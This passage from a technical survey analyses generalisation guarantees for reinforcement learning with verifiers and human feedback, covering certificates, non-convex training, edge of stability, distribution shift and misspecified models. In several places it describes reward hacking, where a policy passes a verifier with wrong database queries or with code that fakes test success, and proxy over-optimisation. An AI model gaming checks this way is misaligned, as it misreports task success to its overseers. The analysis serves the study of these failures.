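Lamb and colleagues require the original judge to be independent of the data used for the certificate, which is hard to check for public datasets. BeaverTails, for example, appeared in 2023, before Lamb and colleagues' judges, so the developers of those judges could have trained on it.

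### Measured reward and true reward

These certificates weaken the overfitting argument. For a policy with a short enough code, the proxy reward on new prompts is provably close to the proxy reward in training, so the policy has not merely fitted accidents of its dataset. But harm from a flawed proxy does not require that kind of failure. In RLVR the proxy reward is the verifier's score, and

average true reward = average proxy reward − average (proxy reward − true reward).

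The certificate puts a lower limit on the average proxy reward and no limit on the average difference between the two.

In the database task, a policy can pass the verifier more often than it is correct. The verifier used by Zhu and colleagues accepts any query that returns the same result as a reference query. Suppose a question asks for the orders placed in 2023, and the policy's query leaves out the date. If the database contains only orders from 2023, the results match and the verifier accepts a wrong query. Now suppose the policy passes on 80% of prompts, its certificate guarantees a pass rate of at least 70%, and 30 of the 80 percentage points come from wrong queries like this one. The policy's true accuracy is 50%, but the certificate is still correct because it only guarantees the pass rate.

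Exploiting the verifier could even lead to a tighter certificate. A trick that works on every prompt, such as code that makes the test program report success, raises the measured reward and may take very few bits to describe. The theorem then guarantees that the trick will keep working on new prompts, so a short description is not evidence that a policy pursues the intended goal.

The same theorem would certify the true reward if someone could measure it on the sampled prompts, because the bound applies to any bounded score, including one not used in training. For the database task, for example, Zhu and colleagues trained on a three-level reward and certified plain accuracy.

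The certificates also cover only average error over the distribution that produced the sample, so a judge with a certified error of 17% could make all its mistakes on the most dangerous responses. Zhu and colleagues note that their bounds fail when the type of task changes, unless labelled data from the new tasks are available. With such data, the formula no longer includes the code length, and the certificate becomes an ordinary test on the new tasks.

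AI judges have the same problem as reward models when developers train another model to score well with them. Lamb and colleagues' certificate assumes that the judged model's weights, settings and mix of prompts stay the same, so it no longer applies after such training.

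## What changes when training is non-convex?

The certificates in the previous section hold for any model that training returns, so they don't identify which model that will be. The simplest classical guarantee assumes that training returns the model with the lowest training error. Gradient descent justifies this assumption when the loss is convex. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and the guarantees that remain are much weaker.

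### What gradient descent guarantees

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a loss has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose the curvature of L is at most β in every direction and η ≤ 1/β. If L is convex with a minimum at w*, a standard result bounds the remaining gap after K steps:

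L(w_K) − L(w*) ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2ηK).

With enough steps, training therefore gets as close as we like to the lowest training error, wherever it starts.

For the non-convex case we can start from an exact formula for one step, which Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives for any twice-differentiable loss:

L(w_{k+1}) − L(w_k) = −(η/2)‖∇L(w_k)‖²(2 − ηr_k).

Here r_k is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. If the curvature is at most β and η ≤ 1/β, the last bracket is at least 1, so every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². The total fall cannot exceed L(w₀) − L_min, where L_min is the lowest possible loss. At least one of the first K gradients must therefore satisfy

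‖∇L‖² ≤ 2(L(w₀) − L_min)/(ηK).

Training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point could be the global minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, there are proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training error. They track the network's predictions on the n training examples instead of its weights. Let u be the vector of prediction errors. With squared loss and infinitely small steps, u changes at the rate −Ku/n, where K is an n × n matrix called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry of K measures how much a weight change that raises one prediction also raises another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) shows that, as width goes to infinity, K stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. For finite width, *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) gives the bound ‖u(t)‖²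 ≤ e^(−λ₀t/n)‖u(0)‖², which holds with high probability if the infinite-width limit of K has smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0, the network is wide enough, and the weights stay near their initial values.

The weights need to move very little because there are so many of them. Suppose the output is a sum over m hidden units, scaled by 1/√m. Changing every output weight by about 1/√m changes the sum by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. The weights start with a typical size of 1, so with a million units each one moves by about 0.1%. The proof works because the network is almost linear in its weights over such a short distance, and the squared loss of a linear model is convex.

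A network in this "lazy" regime keeps the features it had at initialisation, whereas useful networks generally learn new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the result a controlled theorem in a particular limit and notes that the original papers never claimed that all useful networks behave this way. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) argue in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that the regime cannot explain how well wide deep networks perform.

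Measurements of curvature also show that ordinary networks leave the regime. In the infinite-width limit, the curvature of the loss hardly changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained VGG, a standard image classifier, with steps small enough to approximate continuous training. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

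### The edge of stability

The descent argument can fail as sharpness rises. On the quadratic loss ½Sx², which has sharpness S, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so x converges to the minimum only if S is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, this threshold is 200. A sharpness of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x shrinks towards the minimum. A sharpness of 250 gives −1.5, so x swings back and forth by growing amounts.

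When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at each step, the sharpness typically rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or slightly above it. The loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. A smaller step size can avoid it, but training the VGG network that way would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. Proofs that assume the loss falls at every step therefore do not cover training at practical step sizes.

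The loss ½Sx², with the sharpness S treated as a second weight, shows why training does not diverge. The gradient with respect to S is ½x², so each step at learning rate η lowers S by ηx²/2. Once S exceeds 2/η, the swings in x grow, and larger swings lower S faster until it falls back below 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe the same feedback for general losses in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They average out the swings to obtain a smooth path, the central flow, along which the sharpness never exceeds 2/η and the loss falls steadily even when the actual loss spikes. Their derivation is informal, but the path closely matched real training runs.

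Theorists have since found stronger mathematical support for parts of this account. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, for losses in which one part is scaled up as the step size shrinks. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a different continuous model that also reproduces the spikes.

Convergence proofs cover much simpler problems than deep networks. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) proves convergence for certain losses that depend on the product of two variables. In *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025) study problems such as finding several numbers with a given product. They find that moderately large steps lead to a minimum that is not the flattest available, while a critical step size leads slowly to the flattest one. With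 still larger steps, gradient descent ends up jumping forever between two points on either side of the minimum.

Litman offers an explanation of why training reaches the edge. Summing the one-step formula shows that if the squared step lengths sum to infinity and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. But the sum can be finite when a run converges quickly, as on a convex quadratic with small steps, and then the average need not approach 2/η. Why networks sharpen is still unexplained. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that they sharpen more with larger datasets, greater depth and larger batches. With small random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value.

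### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning also has non-convex problems, though some of them have global guarantees. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. In the tabular case, the policy has a separate adjustable number θ(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient is

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ).

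V is the expected reward, d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average, and γ is the discount on future rewards.

If d and π are positive everywhere, the gradient is zero only when every advantage is zero, and a policy with no better action available in any state is optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that training can reach the global optimum in this setting even though the problem is not concave. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the policy's shortfall from optimal performance shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, as long as training has some chance of starting in every state. The constant in that rate can be very large, because the gradient for an action shrinks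 as the policy makes that action less likely.

A tabular language model would need separate numbers for every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Real policies instead share weights across states and actions, so raising the probability of one action changes the probabilities of others. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that even a softmax of a linear function can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima in the worst case. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) recovers global convergence for some linear policies in bandit problems, where the learner makes one choice with no later states. Neither result covers neural network policies.

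### Choosing among equally good solutions

Even when training reaches the maximum of its objective, many settings of the weights may share that maximum. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to end at some of these settings rather than others.

Suppose a linear model has weights a and b and a single training example, which it fits exactly when a + 2b = 5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). From (3, 0), it stops at (3.4, 0.8). A method that changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2.5). All three solutions fit the example exactly, but for a new input whose output is a, they predict 1, 3.4 and 0. *Deep learning* (2021) gives the general rule that gradient descent on linear least squares finds the exact fit closest to its starting point.

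Similarly, when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this kind of result to a broad family of optimisers and to networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. Each optimiser maximises a margin, but the distance measure that defines the margin varies between optimisers, so they can lead to different solutions.

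The choice of optimiser does not always matter. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers, most of them forms of momentum. After they corrected for each optimiser's overall scaling of the gradient, the loss and sharpness curves almost coincided at low learning rates and separated only near the edge of stability. The ten did not include optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

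For alignment, this means that "the policy that maximises the proxy" may describe more than one policy. Two policies can earn the same proxy reward on every training prompt but different true rewards on new ones. Anyone who predicts harm from the proxy alone has to show either that every maximiser is harmful or that training favours a harmful one.

### What alignment arguments ask of the optimiser

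Arguments about optimising a proxy make three different demands on training, and non-convexity affects them differently.

| What training must do | Effect of non-convexity | Where the demand appears |
|---|---|---|
| Attain the exact maximum of the proxy | No general guarantee for deep networks | Theorems about optimal policies for a misspecified reward |
| Improve the proxy steadily by local steps | Improvement can stop at a local peak, and at the edge of stability it holds only over longer periods | Arguments that follow the true reward along the training path |
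| Keep higher-scoring candidates | None | Best-of-n |

We can still predict a decline in the true reward T from the local version. If training follows the gradient of the proxy P in very small steps, T changes at the rate ∇T·∇P. T starts to fall where this product turns negative, whether or not training reaches a maximum. To predict harm this way, we need to know the product's sign along the training path, which the location of the global maximum does not determine.

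Maier and colleagues use the selection version. They consider the distribution of models that a training procedure can return, restrict it to the fraction α with the highest proxy scores, and let α shrink towards zero. This describes a developer who runs training many times and keeps the best result. It does not describe a single longer run, which can produce models that shorter runs never return. They therefore have to assume that more training acts like stricter selection, though not that it reaches the exact maximum.

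### A proxy with two peaks

Suppose one number x describes a policy's behaviour, the reference policy has x = 0, and

proxy reward P(x) = 96x − 84x² + 28x³ − 3x⁴,
true reward T(x) = 3x − x².

The proxy has slope −12(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4), so it peaks at x = 1 and x = 4, with a valley at x = 2.

| x | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (local peak) | 37 | 2 |
| 2 (valley) | 32 | 2 |
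| 4 (global peak) | 64 | −4 |

An exact optimiser chooses x = 4, which is worse than the reference policy. Gradient ascent from x = 0 with a step size of 0.005 climbs to x = 1 and stops. The true reward rises from 0 to 2 and never declines. The theorem that the proxy's maximum is harmful is still correct, but it does not apply to this training run.

The safe result depends on the step size, starting point and search method, which the two reward functions don't specify. With a step size of 0.025, the first step goes from 0 to 2.4, jumping over the valley, and ascent then continues to 4. The true reward rises to 1.44 and then falls to −4, which is over-optimisation. Ascent from just to the right of x = 2 also ends at 4, even with tiny steps. Selection doesn't have to cross the valley either, since any candidate between about 2.6 and 4.7 outscores the local peak.

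The result also depends on how the policy is parameterised. Suppose the policy instead has a separate probability for each of the five options x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is a tabular problem with one state, so policy gradient with exact gradients is guaranteed to converge to the global optimum, which here is the harmful policy of always choosing x = 4. The policy can move probability directly from option 1 to option 4 without crossing the valley.

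Non-convexity therefore removes the proof that training on this proxy must end in harm, but it does not prove that training is safe. A proof of safety would have to show that no route from the reference policy leads to a harmful peak, given the step size, noise and parameterisation the developers use. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

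## What changes when the learner produces its own data?

A policy's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next one. A self-driving car that drifts towards the kerb, for example, starts to receive camera images from near the kerb. The premise that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution then fails, however well training minimises the loss.

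Let d_t(s) be the probability that a policy π is in state s at step t, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then

d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ d_t(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Since π appears in the formula, training that changes the policy also changes the states it visits. A test set collected under another policy measures the new policy's error on the wrong states. The RLVR certificates avoid this problem because they score the policy on answers that it generates itself.

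### Compounding errors in imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's recorded states and actions as an ordinary labelled dataset. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε on the states the expert visits. The derivation of the bound has three parts.

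1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at step t on the expert's states.
2. After a mistake, the learner may reach states that the training data never covered, where nothing limits its error. It could pay the full cost on every remaining step, which is at most T in total.
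3. The T values of ε_t add up to Tε, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 failed steps, which is every step of the task. A learner can reach it by always making a ruinous mistake at the first step and none afterwards, since its average error rate is still 1%. If the risk is 1% at every step and one mistake ruins the rest of the task, the expected number of failed steps is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. The same predictor would make one mistake on average if it always received the correct previous output.

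### Collecting corrections from the expert

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the expert's advice on the states that the learner reaches.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

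If ε now stands for the error rate on the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, we compare a run in which the learner acts for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which it acts for t − 1 steps. The runs differ only in who acts at step t, so the extra cost of the longer one is at most u times the probability that the learner makes a mistake at that step. Adding up all T comparisons gives uTε. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 instead of 100.

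This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't help, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. The expert also has to label whatever states the learner reaches, and some policy in the class must do well across all of them. The number of training rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. The guarantee covers the best policy from any round, which may not be the last one. The proof also assumes either a strongly convex loss or some other learner with low regret in the online-learning sense, and there is no general guarantee that deep networks meet either condition.

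Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger did better because its dataset included those situations. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where only one part of the input depended on earlier predictions. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

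### When the horizon penalty disappears

Pre-training a language model is a form of behaviour cloning. The model learns to predict the next token of human text, but when it generates text, its own earlier tokens become the input. A 2024 theorem by Foster, Block and Misra removes the dependence on length that makes the T²ε bound seem to imply that long outputs must be bad. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem.

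The theorem concerns n complete sequences drawn independently from the expert and a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy. Training returns the policy in Π that gives the data the highest likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here over complete sequences. For any quality score between 0 and 1 for the whole sequence, the learner's expected score is at most D below the expert's. With a million policies, 10,000 sequences and δ at 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.06, whether a sequence has ten tokens or ten thousand.

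The theorem does not contradict the quadratic bound, because Ross and Bagnell take a per-step error rate as given, while likelihood training on complete sequences limits the error of the whole sequence. The guarantee also depends on the fixed scale of the score. If each step can add up to 1 to the loss, the possible loss is T times larger, so the guarantee becomes TD, which grows linearly with T.

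The result requires exact likelihood maximisation, realisability, and a class whose size does not grow with sequence length, which is possible if the policy uses the same weights at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without realisability, the squared distance can grow in proportion to sequence length even when the class contains a good policy.

### A reward model under a new policy

A reward model trained on the reference policy's outputs has a similar problem once the policy changes. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on output y. Its average error under the new policy π is

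Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × e(y) ≤ C_max × (average error under π_ref),

where C_max is the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for any output. This is a change-of-measure inequality, because it expresses an average under one distribution in terms of another. The ratio measures coverage, or how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to what the new policy does. If π produces an output that π_ref never produces, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

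Suppose the reward model gives the maximum score of 1 to some outputs worth 0 and scores everything else correctly. If these bad outputs make up 1% of what the reference policy produces, the average error is 1%. If training then makes them 50 times as likely, they become half of what the policy produces, and the same reward model's average error rises to 50%.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that does not need a limit on the largest ratio:

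|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution).

C is the square root of the average squared probability ratio under that distribution. In the example, C is about 5.03 and the mean squared error is 0.01, so the bound is 0.503, compared with an actual gap of 0.5. Tang and colleagues also split C into a factor for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the policy. The inequality is hard to use in practice because computing the mean squared error requires the true reward, which preference labels do not measure directly.

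A change-of-measure argument bounds the damage but does not show that any will occur, because a policy could also move towards outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Optimisation makes overestimates more likely because it selects outputs with high predicted reward. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested this effect in a simulation of matching refugees to cities, designed so that no policy could achieve higher employment than random assignment. A standard method, which fits a model to past outcomes and uses it to choose and evaluate a new policy, still estimated gains of about 60%.

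The usual safeguards do not rule this out. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the model is accurate on held-out data and evaluation uses a separate sample, but the estimated gain is arbitrarily large and false. Regularisation, for instance, pulls a model's estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This bias hardly affects accuracy on past data, but it can matter a great deal once a new policy makes the scarce cases common. A second model trained the same way has the same bias. In the refugee simulation, the estimates overstated the gain, but the true outcome did not change. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, researchers from one of the original matching studies established real gains using a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

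### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on its data distribution but leads to a policy with high regret. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

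A simple version of the positive result follows from change of measure. If the optimised policy maximises the proxy, its proxy reward is at least that of the truly best policy, so its regret is at most the sum of the reward model's errors under the two policies. If every output has probability at least p under the reference policy, and the reward model's average error under that policy is ε, then each of these errors is at most ε/p, and regret is at most 2ε/p.

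This guarantee is useful when there are few possible outputs. But there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, so the least likely one has a reference probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. Guaranteeing low regret this way would require a reward-model error even smaller than that.

For the negative result, suppose the reference policy produces a worthless output with probability ε and the reward model gives that output the highest score. The reward model's average error over the reference policy's outputs can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking ε, but an exact optimiser always chooses the worthless output.

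RLHF usually limits such shifts by penalising the proxy reward r by β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The policy that maximises this penalised objective gives output y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β). If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under π_ref, so coverage is finite. That limit can still be very large, at about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

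Suppose a bad output has reference probability 0.001, proxy reward 1 and true reward 0, and all other outputs have proxy and true rewards of 0.5. The exact solutions are as follows.

| Penalty β | Probability of the bad output | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

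As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. A strong penalty prevents most of this harm, but it would equally suppress a rare output whose true reward was 1. The right strength also depends on how rare the bad outputs are. If the bad output's reference probability were one in a million, its probability at β = 0.05 would be only about 2%. Fluri and colleagues also conclude that error-regret mismatch can persist under regularisation.

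A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on the probability ratio. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of a group of outputs from one in a million to 10%, leaving the relative probabilities within and outside the group unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 1.06 nats, although each output in the group is 100,000 times more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a KL constraint does not guarantee a bounded ratio and makes coverage within the permitted KL distance a separate assumption.

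### Collecting new preferences during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, much as DAgger collects new advice. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In on-policy DPO, each round compares responses from the current policy. If the first batch is large enough, it moves the policy closer to the target. The policy's next responses then better cover what the target policy would produce, which makes the next batch of comparisons more informative.

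On-policy training needs about C ln(1/ε) comparisons to get within ε of the target, where C is the coverage coefficient in the analysis. In the worst case, any method that uses only comparisons between the initial policy's responses needs about C/ε². For ε = 0.01, these come to about 4.6C and 10,000C comparisons, ignoring constants. The first on-policy batch still has to be large enough to overcome poor initial coverage, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the target.

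The proof assumes that the target belongs to a simple linear class of policies and that the annotator's choices always follow the true reward. If annotators consistently prefer answers that only look correct, new comparisons help the policy reach the wrong target faster. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated training on feedback from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

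Data from a fixed policy may be enough if they cover the target policy, even if they don't cover every policy that training might consider. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites results for objectives with a KL penalty in which about 1/ε examples suffice under this condition. With online data collection, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Both results measure performance by the penalised objective, so neither shows that the target policy has a high true reward.

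### What replaces independence

Some proofs can replace independence with a martingale argument. In DAgger, each policy is fixed before it generates its next trajectories, so the difference between its expected loss and its observed loss averages zero, given everything that has happened so far. The running sum of these differences is a martingale. With N rounds of m trajectories and losses between 0 and 1, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality implies that the average expected loss exceeds the average observed loss by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 total trajectories and δ at 5%, this is about 0.025. The guarantee covers each policy on the states it visited at the time, but not how the final policy would do in a new environment.

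Online regret bounds don't require independence either, but they only compare the learner with the best single policy on the same sequence of data, which the learner's actions helped produce. If the car spends all its time in a ditch, even the best policy for that data may drive badly, and low regret means only that the learner does nearly as well. DAgger's guarantee therefore also depends on the assumption that some policy does well on the states collected.

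With coverage, developers can reuse old data without predicting unseen outcomes. Inverse probability weighting multiplies each measured outcome by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the old probabilities are known and the new policy was chosen without using the evaluation data, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, but the weighting increases its variance. For the policy that made bad outputs 50 times more likely, 10,000 measured outcomes would give about as precise an estimate as 400 outcomes sampled from the new policy. Developers would also have to measure the true reward, since reweighting proxy scores only estimates the new policy's average proxy score.

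Performative prediction deals with models whose deployment changes their future data. A recommender system, for example, can change what its users like. Maier and colleagues mention this effect as another reason trained models fall short of their objectives, but leave it out of their argument for loss of control because they consider the theory too preliminary. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model's deployment would produce.

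Suppose a recommender shows an amount θ of some genre, and viewers' taste for that genre is z = 1 + θ/4 because exposure increases it. Measured satisfaction is zθ − θ²/2. Retraining treats the latest z as fixed, so it sets θ = z. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 1, 1.25, 1.31, approaching a stable value of 4/3, where satisfaction is about 0.89. Satisfaction would be 1 at θ = 2, but retraining doesn't get there because each round leaves out the recommender's effect on taste.

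Repeated retraining does not always converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that guarantees convergence to a unique stable point if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the data distribution changes slowly enough as the model changes. In the recommender example, this means taste must rise by less than one unit per unit of exposure. If it rises by 1.5 units, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, with no restriction on how strongly the model affects the data, that any online algorithm whose average regret goes to zero converges to performative stability, though not necessarily to the optimum.

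The performative optimum also isn't always what the designer wants. At θ = 2, the recommender scores better partly because it has changed viewers' tastes more. If the designer wanted to serve viewers' existing tastes, measured satisfaction is a misspecified reward, and accounting for the recommender's influence would make the problem worse.

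## What changes when no model in the class is correct?

Several guarantees in the previous section, including those for DAgger and for behaviour cloning on complete sequences, rely on the class having a good member. Without one, the agnostic guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the trained model is nearly as good as the best model in the class.

### The agnostic guarantee

In symbols, the guarantee is L(f̂) ≤ L(f_H) + ε, where f̂ is the trained model and f_H the best member of the class. To prove it, suppose that training error and true error differ by at most ε/2 for every member, and that f̂ has the lowest training error. Then

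L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(f_H) + ε/2 ≤ L(f_H) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence and the middle one uses exact minimisation. No step requires f_H to be correct. More data shrinks ε but leaves L(f_H) unchanged.

Even when L(f_H) is small, f_H can have large errors in a small region. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which optimisation leads to that region. Suppose a company chooses a treatment amount t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then falls steadily back to 0 at t = 1. The company has unlimited past data, with t chosen uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin. The best line has a slope of 99.5 and accounts for 96% of the variance in outcomes.

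| Treatment t | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| 0.99 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 0 |

The company picks t = 1, where the prediction is highest, and gets nothing. Past outcomes averaged 50, so it expected to gain 49.5 and instead lost 50. In the refugee simulation the gain was only smaller than predicted, but here the outcome gets worse, because between t = 0.99 and t = 1 the true outcome falls to zero while the prediction rises.

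Splitting the sample does not reveal the problem, because with unlimited data both halves give the same line. Bastani and colleagues also count the line as well calibrated, but it passes only a coarse check. Among the top tenth of predictions, the average prediction is 94.5 and the average outcome is 90.9. Among the top hundredth, the averages are 99 and 50. A company that knew where to look would find the error, but with many variables there are too many small regions to check.

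If the class contained the true function, unlimited data would remove the error, but limited data may not. In a second construction, a refugee's outcome is bx wherever they live, where x is a personal trait that averages zero. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, so the data barely distinguish an effect of x from an effect of x that exists only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits b equally between the two. The fitted model therefore predicts bx in city B and bx/2 in city A, and assigning people by these predictions sends everyone with negative x to A. The predicted average gain is about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

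These examples undermine a common practice. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the evidence for the improvement came from a model, and in 35 of those it was the same model used to optimise the decision.

### Where a Bayesian learner ends up

A Bayesian learner gives each model in its class a weight and, after each observation, multiplies that weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the data are independent draws from a distribution P*, the log of the ratio of P₁'s weight to P₂'s grows on average by KL(P*‖P₂) − KL(P*‖P₁) per observation. In a finite class with one member closest to P* in KL divergence, nearly all the weight therefore ends up on that member, whether or not it is correct.

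The closest model need not be the best one for decisions. Suppose a maintenance command deletes data on 1% of runs and, independently, prints a long log on 80% of them. Model A puts the risk of deletion at 0.01% and has the correct probability for a long log. Model B has the correct risk of deletion but puts the probability of a long log at 50%. The KL divergences are about 0.04 for A and 0.19 for B, so after 1,000 runs A almost certainly has nearly all the weight. If a clean run has utility 1 and a deletion has utility −1,000, A predicts an average utility of 0.9 per run, but the true average is about −9. Model B would have led to the right decision, but it gets almost no weight because log length, which doesn't matter to the user, affects the likelihood more than rare deletions do.

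Sometimes the posterior doesn't even settle on the closest model in any reasonable time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). For the rest, x was uniform between −1 and 1 and y was random noise around zero. Their class contained polynomials of degree up to 50, each with noise of the same size at every x, so no member was correct. The flat line y = 0 was still the best member in KL divergence and in squared error, and the prior gave it substantial weight. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly.

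A Bayesian prediction averages over many models. High-degree curves can agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average has low variance at x = 0 and higher variance elsewhere, much like the real noise. No single model in the class can reproduce this pattern. The average therefore assigns higher probability to the data than the best single model does, even though its squared error is worse.

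Grünwald and van Ommen chose these data to make Bayesian inference perform badly, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Bayesian inference eventually recovered in their experiments, but it took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. They infer that it might never recover with infinitely many. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that this happens in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation changes the weights less. An algorithm that chose this power from the data did far better than standard Bayes when no model in the class was correct, and nearly as well or better when one was.

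### Small errors in reinforcement learning

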